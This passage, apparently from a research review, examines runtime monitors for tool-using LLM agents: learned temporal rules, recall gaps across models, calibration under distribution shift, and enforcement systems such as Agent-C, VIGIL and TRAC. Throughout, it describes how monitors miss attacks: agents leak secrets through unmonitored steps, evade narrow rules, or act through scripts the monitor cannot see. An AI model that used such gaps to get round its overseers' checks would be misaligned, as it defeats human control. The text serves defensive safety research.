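| DeepSeek Chat | 0.19 | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 84% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 79% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.64 | 31% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.81 | 27% | 6% |

Recall never exceeds the reported bound, and it has a correlation of −0.87 with entropy. It had no significant correlation with a general measure of model capability. But the bound explains little of the decline in recall among the first six models, where recall falls by 50 percentage points and the bound falls by 19. Zhang attributes the rest partly to rules learned from a different model. The monitor also ran with only six of its eight rules, because the other two fired on more than 5% of harmless tasks.

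### General rules and the entropy claim

The theorem depends on the first step of its proof, which is true only of very specific rules. Zhang argues that two different rules never detect the same pattern, but one rule can still detect many patterns. F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) matches "r s", "r r s", "r z s" and infinitely many other sequences. A single rule that blocks every send would catch every leak in the example. The limit on what rules can detect is how general they can become before they fire on too many safe episodes, which C_n doesn't measure.

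Zhang also claims that if the entropy is at least log₂(n + 1), then C_n is at most n/(n + 1). This is false even for one-pattern rules. Take n = 1, one pattern with probability 0.8 and four with probability 0.05 each. The entropy is

0.8 × 0.322 + 4 × 0.05 × 4.322 = 1.12 bits,

which is above log₂ 2 = 1. The claimed cap is one half, but a rule for the commonest pattern covers 0.8. Rare patterns can add a lot of entropy while taking away little coverage. The claim wouldn't apply to the Gemini results anyway, because for eight rules it requires at least log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits.

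Conversely, Zhang writes that any such monitor does better than chance if the entropy is below 1 bit. Entropy that low means that one pattern accounts for more than half of the attacks, but a monitor benefits only if it has a rule for that pattern. For Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy was 0.72 bits, but recall was 31%.

### Recomputing the Gemini figures

The two numbers reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.81 bits and a C₈ of 0.27, cannot both be correct for the same distribution. If the eight most common patterns have a total probability of 0.27, no rarer pattern can have a probability above their average, 0.27/8 = 0.034. The rarer patterns make up the remaining 0.73, so they contribute at least 0.73 × log₂(1/0.034), or about 3.6 bits, which is more than the reported total of 2.81.

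Zhang's table of clusters has enough data to recompute both the entropy and C₈. It lists 135 missed attacks on this model: seven clusters of 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 6 attacks, and 81 single cases that resemble no other. If each single case counts as its own pattern, the entropy is about 5.9 bits. The eight most common patterns are then the seven clusters plus one single case, so C₈ is 55/135, or 0.41. The reported entropy of 2.81 bits is log₂ 7, which is the value for seven equal clusters without the 81 single cases.

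Another problem is that Zhang describes extracting the patterns only from attacks that the monitor missed, and a bound computed from misses doesn't limit recall on all attacks. Suppose a monitor catches the 90% of attacks that share one pattern and misses the rest, which are all different. C₈ computed from the misses would be tiny, even though recall is 90%. This hardly matters for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the monitor missed 94% of attacks, but it matters for the models with high recall.

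Recall did not improve when Zhang learned new rules from Gemini's own attacks. Zhang takes this as confirmation of the theorem, but even the reported bound of 27% would allow recall to rise 21 percentage points from the original 6%. The learner's 2% minimum does not explain the result either, because each of the seven clusters accounts for more than 4% of the missed attacks. Something else must have prevented the improvement, perhaps the limit on false alarms.

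Two findings still hold after these corrections. First, the same rules caught 75% of attacks on one model and 6% on another, so recall measured on one model is poor evidence of recall on another. Second, the Gemini attacks were diverse. Of the 135 missed attacks, 81 had a pattern that occurred only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that another such attack has a new pattern is 81/135, or 60%, with a typical error of up to 7 points. A developer who wrote a rule for each of the 88 patterns in the table could catch all 135 attacks and still expect to miss about 60% of further attacks of this kind. The figure depends on how similar two attacks must be to count as the same pattern, and it assumes that the attacks are independent draws.

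Zhang proposes an entropy test before deployment, in which the developer collects at least 50 attacks on the new model, then uses temporal rules if the entropy is below 0.5 bits and a neural or probabilistic monitor if it is above 2 bits. But a developer with 50 attacks can run the monitor on them and count the alarms, which measures recall to within about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence and requires no theory about patterns. Zhang also doesn't test whether neural or probabilistic monitors would catch the scattered attacks.

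### New models, tools and tasks

The Good-Turing estimate covers unseen patterns from the same source as the sample. In *distribution shift*, the source itself changes.

Changing an agent's language model can introduce unsafe behaviour that the training episodes do not contain. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that withholds an agent's answer when the run's records look unreliable. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld answers on 33.5% of tasks and cut the share of wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%. With three open-weight models, it chose which answers to withhold no better than chance.

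This result is weaker evidence of a failure to transfer than it appears, because the monitor may not have worked well in the first place. A stricter check of the GPT-4o-mini runs covered 186 tasks on which the monitor withheld an answer. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 100 of them wrongly, fewer than the 130 or so expected if the same number of tasks had been chosen at random. The study is also about wrong answers rather than unsafe actions.

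*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists other causes, including changes to tool interfaces, outdated information in an agent's memory, and contexts longer than those in training. The right response depends on the cause. If the office replaces its e-mail tool with one that shares links, the predicate for s may no longer detect a send. A programmer can then update the predicate and keep the rule. If the agent starts to do payroll, it will read secrets constantly, and a rule that used to cause few false alarms may cause many. The developer then needs new safe episodes, which are easy to collect. A new way of leaking data is much harder to prepare for, because nobody has an example of it.

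A monitor that raises an alarm at anything unfamiliar can stop a system that is working safely. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the cart moved very differently from how it had in training, but the pole stayed up.

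### When the monitor changes the agent's behaviour

When a monitor blocks actions, the agent reacts, so its behaviour shifts away from what was recorded without the monitor. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that runs recorded without a monitor may not be enough to work out the trade-off between false alarms and misses once the monitor is on.

Suppose two office agents produce identical logs when nothing blocks them. When a monitor stops them from sending a secret, the first asks for approval and the second copies the secret into a shared folder. The monitor makes the first agent safe, but the second still exposes the secret. No analysis of the logs recorded without the monitor could tell the two agents apart.

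*The Verifier Tax* (2026) studies this effect in tool-using agents by counting safe successes, unsafe successes and failures separately.

Calibration can become circular for the same reason. If developers adjust the monitor using the calibration results, the adjusted monitor produces episodes that differ from the ones used for calibration. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of adaptive cruise control, concludes that such a change requires fresh calibration or another bound.

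A more direct solution is to freeze the monitor, switch it on and collect new runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for control systems and derives a distribution for the probability that a run stays safe. If 299 independent runs produce no failures, that probability is at least 99% with 95% confidence. This result accounts for any reaction the agent has to the monitor. But if only one episode in 10,000 is unsafe even without a monitor, 299 clean runs don't show that the monitor helps.

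### Bounds that allow for a limited shift

Developers can also allow for shift when they calibrate. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the distance between the distributions of past and future episodes is at most ε, an error that occurs in 3% of past episodes can occur in at most 3% + ε of future ones. So to keep the error rate at or below δ after the shift, developers calibrate for the stricter rate δ − ε.

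Zhao and colleagues apply this idea to STL monitors. Under total variation, their condition on the number of calibration episodes simplifies to

K ≥ 1/(δ − ε) − 1.

The table gives the price of a 5% bound on the miss rate, if one ordinary episode in 10,000 is unsafe.

| Allowed shift ε | Unsafe calibration episodes | Ordinary episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 190,000 |
| 1% | 24 | 240,000 |
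| 4% | 99 | 990,000 |
| 4.9% | 999 | about 10 million |
| 5% or more | no useful bound exists | – |

The stricter threshold usually also causes more false alarms. It follows from the last row that if 10% of future leaks follow a pattern that could not occur in the past, the distance is at least 10%, and no amount of past data can support a 5% bound.

Even a small change can use up most of the permitted failure rate. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on simulated drones with a permitted failure rate of 20%. Reducing the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9 produced an estimated shift of 17.2%, so they had to calibrate for a failure rate of 2.8%. With 500 calibration runs, that means using the 487th smallest score instead of the 401st.

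The correction works when the shift is within the limit. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, tested it on simulated F-16 flights with more noise than the calibration runs had. The method that bounds the whole formula's robustness reached the target of 80% conformal coverage only with the correction. A more readable method, which gives a separate bound for each predicate, reached 80% even without the correction because its bounds are looser.

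The main difficulty is choosing ε. In the drone study, Zhao and colleagues estimated it from runs under the new conditions. That is reasonable for checking the method, but a developer who already has 500 such runs could calibrate on them directly. Without such runs, ε is an assumption about how much future conditions will differ. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often unknown and suggest treating it as a safety margin.

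### Adapting the threshold and relearning the rules

*Adaptive conformal prediction* avoids the need to choose ε by adjusting the monitor after each outcome. Lin and colleagues use it to predict the robustness of an STL formula over the near future. The monitor's current error level, δₜ, changes according to

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where δ is the target, γ is the step size, and eₜ is 1 if the latest prediction region failed to contain the true value and 0 if it succeeded. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the level by 0.0095 and makes the next prediction more cautious. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one error.

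The average error rate then approaches the target no matter how the data change. If δ₁ = 0.05, the gap after T steps is at most 96/T, so the average is certain to be within one percentage point of the target after 9,600 steps. Caution alone would cause many false alarms, so Lin and colleagues also train new predictors as conditions change and select among them while the system runs. In two simulated racing studies, they report high recall with a smaller loss of precision.

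A limit on the long-run average error rate is weak protection against a single serious leak. If one step in 10,000 is dangerous, a monitor could fail on every dangerous step and still have an average error rate far below 5%. The method also requires someone to check soon afterwards whether each prediction was right, which is easy for a car's position but not for an agent's undetected leak. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) has a similar guarantee for control systems, which limits the share of errors over the whole history. Early tasks in effect calibrate the monitor for later ones, and for the office agent the errors in those early tasks could be real leaks.

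Adapting a threshold also can't make F(r ∧ X s) match "r z s", because that requires new rules. *Periodic relearning* adds recent labelled episodes to the training data and learns the monitor again, either from scratch or by revising the current rules as AutoSpec does. It can handle much larger changes than a robust bound can, but only after someone has found and labelled an example.

How much relearning helps depends on whether unsafe patterns recur. If most leaks repeat a few patterns, one example of each may be enough. If attacks are as varied as those on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a learner that adds one narrow rule per example would keep missing new ones. A single example can still be valuable if it leads to a more general rule. For example, if "r z s" leads a learner to replace F(r ∧ X s) with F(r ∧ (¬a U s)), the new monitor will also catch "r z z s" the first time it occurs. Zhang does not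 settle how far regular relearning could raise recall.

Relearning also affects any statistical guarantee. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which monitors systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, treats recalibration as the start of a new guarantee period unless the existing certificate already covers the change. Replacing the model but keeping the old threshold breaks the guarantee. The same problem would arise for an agent monitor each time its rules or the agent's model changed. An operator who logs 100,000 episodes a month, one in 10,000 of them unsafe, needs nearly two months to collect the 19 unsafe episodes required for a 5% bound on misses. If the agent's model changes every month, the operator cannot collect enough unsafe episodes from any one model to calibrate the monitor for it.

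## What a monitor can certify while an agent runs

A *certificate* is a stated guarantee about a running system, together with the assumptions under which it holds. Calibration bounds how often a monitor errs on episodes like those in its data. Some other methods prove that an agent's tool calls obey a given formula, whatever the language model outputs.

### Three certificates

| Certificate | Example for the office agent | What it requires |
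|---|---|---|
| The run so far has not violated the formula | After "r z", no data has gone out since the unapproved read | A complete record of the run and correct values for the predicates |
| Every run that the system permits will satisfy the formula | The agent will never send data after an unapproved read | The same, plus the power to stop each relevant action before it takes effect |
| Harm will occur with a probability below a stated level | Fewer than one episode in 50,000 leaks a secret | A definition of harm, and data or a model that represents future episodes |

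A certificate about the run so far holds only until the next event. A certificate about all permitted runs holds until the system changes, but it covers only what the formula describes. Only a certificate about harm directly concerns safety, and it is the hardest to obtain because it requires evidence about unsafe episodes.

### Agent-C and compliance by construction

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system that certifies compliance with rules a developer has written. In a shop's customer service, for example, one rule says that before the agent looks up an order, it must have identified the user by e-mail, and that user must own the order. Agent-C handles each tool call in four steps:

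1. The language model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C fetches any facts the rules need from the tools' own data, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to the record of the run and translates the record and the rules into logic. An SMT solver, which works like a SAT solver but also handles numbers and text, searches for a continuation of the run that satisfies every rule.
4. If the solver finds one, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

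The proof works because Agent-C runs a call only if the solver has found a compliant way to continue, so each call that runs leaves the record compliant. If the solver times out, Agent-C rejects the call, so a slow solver can delay the work without allowing a violation.

This guarantee is complete for a rule about what must come *before* an action, but not for a rule about what must come *afterwards*. Suppose the office agent must make an entry in the audit log after reading a secret. Agent-C permits the read because the entry can still follow. If the agent then tries to finish without making the entry, Agent-C ends the run with an error status, but the agent has already read the secret and the log has no entry. The theorem does not cover this run because it applies only to runs that end without an error status.

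Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task and obeys the policy.

| Model | Tasks | Compliant runs, without and with Agent-C | Successes, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| | Airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
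| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| | Airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
| | Airline | 35.3%, 100% | 17.3%, 35.8% |

Agent-C enforces the same policies that the compliance score measures, so the scores of 100% mainly confirm that the software works as the theorem predicts. Enforcement did not reduce the success rate of any of these models, which is a more informative result. With Qwen3-32B, tasks took 44% longer under Agent-C than without a monitor.

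A separate test measured harm against hand-made lists of malicious actions. Without restraints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what a hostile user wanted in five of 17 retail tasks. With Agent-C, it never did so in these tasks or in 17 similar airline tasks. Even if these 34 tasks were a random sample of future attacks, the rate of harm could still be as high as 8.4% (the 95% upper bound).

### VIGIL and one query per rule

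Agent-C's rules relate two calls at a time, but the office agent's rule involves a read, an approval and a send. VIGIL (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor with a rule form that fits this rule exactly. After a read (r), until(r, a, s) forbids a send (s) until there is an approval (a).

VIGIL converts the run into a list of facts, such as "event 1 is a read" and "event 1 comes before event 2", and assumes that anything not on the list did not happen. It turns each rule into one condition per event and uses an SMT solver to check whether the facts contradict those conditions. If the agent proposes the send in "r z s", the condition on event 1 requires an approval between events 1 and 3. The only event between them is z, so the facts contradict the condition, and VIGIL blocks the send. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that causes the contradiction. Here that set contains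 only the condition on event 1, so a reviewer learns which read lacked approval.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the written instructions that accompany an agent's tools into VIGIL's rule forms. Li and colleagues tested the whole system on 152 labelled runs, 72 of which broke a rule.

| Monitor | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 compliant runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
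| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which sets permissions for each call | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The judge is the same language model that VIGIL uses as a translator. The model caught 21 more violations when it only translated the rules and a solver did the checking than it did as a judge. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL's lead over the best alternative was negligible.

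The solver's answers are exact, yet VIGIL made 11 errors. Li and colleagues trace the misses to actions missing from VIGIL's record. In one case, the agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required a check between those two actions, but VIGIL recorded only that a script had run. The false alarms came from faulty translations. One set of instructions restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the translated rule left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

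### Enforcing a learned formula

The theorems behind both systems are about whatever formula they receive, and a learned formula is as acceptable to the solver as a hand-written one. Suppose a learner has returned F(r ∧ X s) for the office agent, the rule that catches a send only when it directly follows a read. VIGIL could enforce an equivalent rule without a single error, and the certificate would be valid for every run, yet the agent could still leak secrets through "r z s". (Agent-C's rule language has no "next" operator, so it would need an extension before it could enforce this rule.)

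Enforcement may even encourage this. If VIGIL stops an agent from sending directly after a read, the agent might list a folder and then send, without intending to evade the monitor. Logs recorded without the monitor would not show how often that happens.

A formula that is too strict also has a valid certificate. For example, a system that enforced G ¬z, which bans every unrelated event, would certainly stop harmless work.

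Written rules can also be incomplete. In a study of 216 runs with published tool instructions, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of them as violations. Some of the faults were in the instructions themselves. For example, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. A monitor that enforced only the written rules would have allowed this. With a learned formula, nobody has stated the intended rule, so a reviewer has no text to check the formula against.

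### From the formula to safety

For a monitor to prevent harm in an unsafe episode, the formula must match the harm, the predicates must have the right values, every relevant event must reach the monitor, and the response must come in time. By the *union bound*, the miss rate is at most the sum of the probabilities that each of these four conditions fails. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

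| Failure | Share of unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
| The formula does not match the harm | 10% |
| A predicate has the wrong value | 3% |
| An event never reaches the monitor | 2% |
| The response comes too late | 1% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 16% |

The monitor misses at most 16% of unsafe episodes, so if one episode in 10,000 is unsafe, it lets through at most 16 unsafe episodes per million. The bound is fairly tight, since the miss rate would be 15.3% if the four failures were independent. Perfect predicates, records and responses would lower the bound only to 10%, because the formula alone contributes 10 percentage points. Proving the solver correct doesn't change any of the four failure probabilities.

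Splitting the problem into four parts loosens the bound on the miss rate. Suppose a developer tests all four parts on the same unsafe episodes and finds no failures. To have 95% confidence in the sum of the four bounds, the developer needs 98.75% confidence in each, and bounding each part's failure rate at 1% takes about 440 unsafe episodes. The bound on the miss rate is then 4%. If the developer had run the whole system on those 440 episodes and it had missed none, the bound would be 0.7%.

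The split is useful when some parts can be tested on data that is easier to collect. A developer can test a predicate on staged messages, and test the record by making harmless calls through every route the agent could use. The developer needs genuine unsafe episodes only to test whether the formula matches the harm.

### Whether the predicates have the right values

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) describe TRAC, a monitor that uses a language model to decide which predicates are true at each step, then applies progression to an LTL formula. They prove that if the model judges every predicate correctly and TRAC reports a violation, no continuation of the run can satisfy the formula.

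The proof doesn't cover cases where TRAC reports nothing. Progression alone can fail to detect that a formula has become impossible to satisfy. For example, the formula F p ∧ G ¬p requires that p happen and also that it never happen, but progression leaves it unchanged while p is absent. Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that such cases are rare in real specifications. A satisfiability check, like the one in Agent-C, would detect them.

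They measured how often six language models gave predicates the right values in three simulated environments.

| Environment | Accuracy of the values |
|---|---|
| Delivering packages by truck | 77% to 79% |
| Cooking a meal | 87% to 99% |
| Science experiments | 98% to 99% |

Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective at this, but the trucking figures are poor, and even 98% accuracy can be too low for a long run. If a run depends on 50 values and errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong. Many such errors won't affect the verdict, but a single wrong value can cause a permanent alarm, so they also built a version of TRAC that resets after each verdict.

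TRAC found violations in the agents' logs more reliably than language models that judged the logs directly. Even when small models supplied its values, and did nothing else, TRAC did better than the largest models did as judges. Giving the judges the correct values at every step didn't reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events rather than the events themselves.

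In another test, models had to judge whether one event ever followed another in artificial traces. Smaller models became less accurate once the events were about ten steps apart, and approached chance as the gap grew. The strongest models remained accurate on this question, but their accuracy declined similarly on a more complex formula.

These results make a good case for leaving temporal reasoning to formulas, but they don't test whether the formulas are right, because Alamdari and colleagues computed the correct answers by applying the same formulas to perfect values. Some of the judges, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind current models.

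### Whether the monitor receives every event

An agent's actions often pass through several pieces of software, and a monitor may be connected to only some of them. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) tests what happens when part of the record is missing. The test agent handles security incidents. It obtains approvals through a local tool and sends reports through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to outside tools. Each report requires an approval for the same incident. Six of the eight attempts to send a report in the test scripts were unsafe.

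| What the temporal monitor receives | Unsafe reports sent, of 6 | Safe reports blocked, of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools, with the incident's identifier | 0 | 0 |
| Both tools, without the identifier | 1 | 0 |
| Only the MCP tool | 0 | 2 |

The rule is the same and correct in all three cases, but the monitor makes errors when information is missing. Without the identifier, it can't distinguish an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B from an approval and a report for one incident, so it allows the report. Without the local tool's events, it receives no record of any approval and blocks both legitimate reports.

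In another of Ferrando's tests, the temporal monitor relied on a yes/no value indicating whether a report contained a secret. When that value was wrong, the temporal monitor allowed the report, but a second monitor that read the text blocked it. Together, the two monitors stopped all six unsafe requests and allowed all 28 safe ones, whereas each on its own let two unsafe requests through. Ferrando wrote the scripts to trigger specific failures, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

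### Whether the response comes in time

Ferrando also proves that a monitor prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

- every action that can have such an effect passes through a point where the system can hold it;
- the system checks and releases actions one at a time;
- the monitor rejects every unsafe action, and the system always waits for its verdict;
- a rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the action.

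The monitor must handle actions one at a time. If the office agent proposes a read and a send together, and the monitor checks each against an empty record, both look harmless. If the read then finishes first, the secret can go out with the send. Agent-C has a related weakness, since its guarantee assumes no other program changes the tools' data between the check and the call.

If the system holds each action until the monitor gives a verdict, a slow monitor delays the agent but lets nothing through unchecked. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average. The solver took 0.27 seconds of that, and translating the rules took nearly all the rest. Delay becomes dangerous if an impatient operator sets the system to release an action when no verdict has arrived.

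A system that blocks actions must also distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. If a monitor for F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) recorded a blocked send as a send, the formula would stay true for the rest of the run, and the monitor would block every later action. Ferrando solves this by applying the rule to the completed actions plus the proposed one, and keeping failed attempts in a separate log for reviewers.

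Sometimes blocking the last action is too late, as with a car that can no longer brake in time or an agent that has run out of time to make a required entry. Alamdari and colleagues address this with a version of TRAC that predicts violations up to three steps ahead. It has the agent's language model generate several possible continuations and counts how many break the formula. If the share is too high, the system chooses the best of five alternative outputs, adds a reminder of the remaining requirement to the prompt, or switches to a copy of the model that has been told only to obey the rules.

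For every combination of model and environment tested, at least one of the three responses lowered the rate of violations without a significant loss of task performance. An operator would still have to find out which response works for a particular agent, and violations could still occur.

The predicted share is also not a certificate. If none of 20 sampled continuations breaks the formula, the 95% upper bound on the risk is still 14%. The samples contain no new input from the environment, so if the office agent is about to open a document with a malicious instruction in it, none of them will reflect that instruction.

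### Safety cases and rare catastrophes

A certificate for a monitor is only one piece of the evidence about a system that a *safety case* brings together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case, long familiar in safety-critical industries, as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough before they develop or deploy them.

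For the office agent, the claim might be that fewer than one episode in 50,000 leaks a secret. The argument would be that at most one episode in 10,000 contains an attempted leak and that the monitor misses at most 16% of these, so at most one episode in 62,500 leaks a secret. A critic would ask whether the rate of attempts stays the same once the monitor is on, and where the 10% for the formula came from.

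For many uses, this kind of statistical argument is good enough. Suppose a shop's agent attempts a wrongful refund in one episode in 10,000, the monitor misses 16% of these, and each missed refund costs the shop 200 dollars. The expected loss is about a third of a cent per episode, probably far less than paying a person to check each refund. The shop also discovers most of its losses when it balances its accounts, so it can correct both the estimate and the rule.

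The argument fails for acts that must almost never happen. If an operator runs 100 million episodes a year and will accept one catastrophe in a thousand years, the probability of a catastrophe per episode must be at most one in 100 billion. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 billion independent episodes without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years of operation. The learner would also have no past catastrophes from which to learn a formula, and an attacker who looks for gaps in the monitor makes future episodes unlike past ones.

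Several layers of protection can together achieve a miss rate too low for any single test to show, provided their errors are largely independent. If two monitors each miss 1% of catastrophic acts and their errors are independent, only one act in 10,000 gets past both. But monitors often share a weakness. If 0.5% of catastrophic acts never appear in the log that both monitors read, at least 0.5% get past both, however different their rules are.

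A better reply is to write a much broader rule for such acts by hand. "The agent never changes the settings of the power plant" doesn't depend on anyone having seen an unsafe change, and it covers every harmful change because it forbids all changes. Enforcement theorems are most valuable for rules like this, since there is little doubt that the formula covers the harm. The monitor must still recognise every action that changes the settings. That is manageable if the agent has a few well-defined tools, but an agent that can run its own code could make the change inside a script, as the agent in VIGIL's test deleted a file without the deletion appearing in the record.
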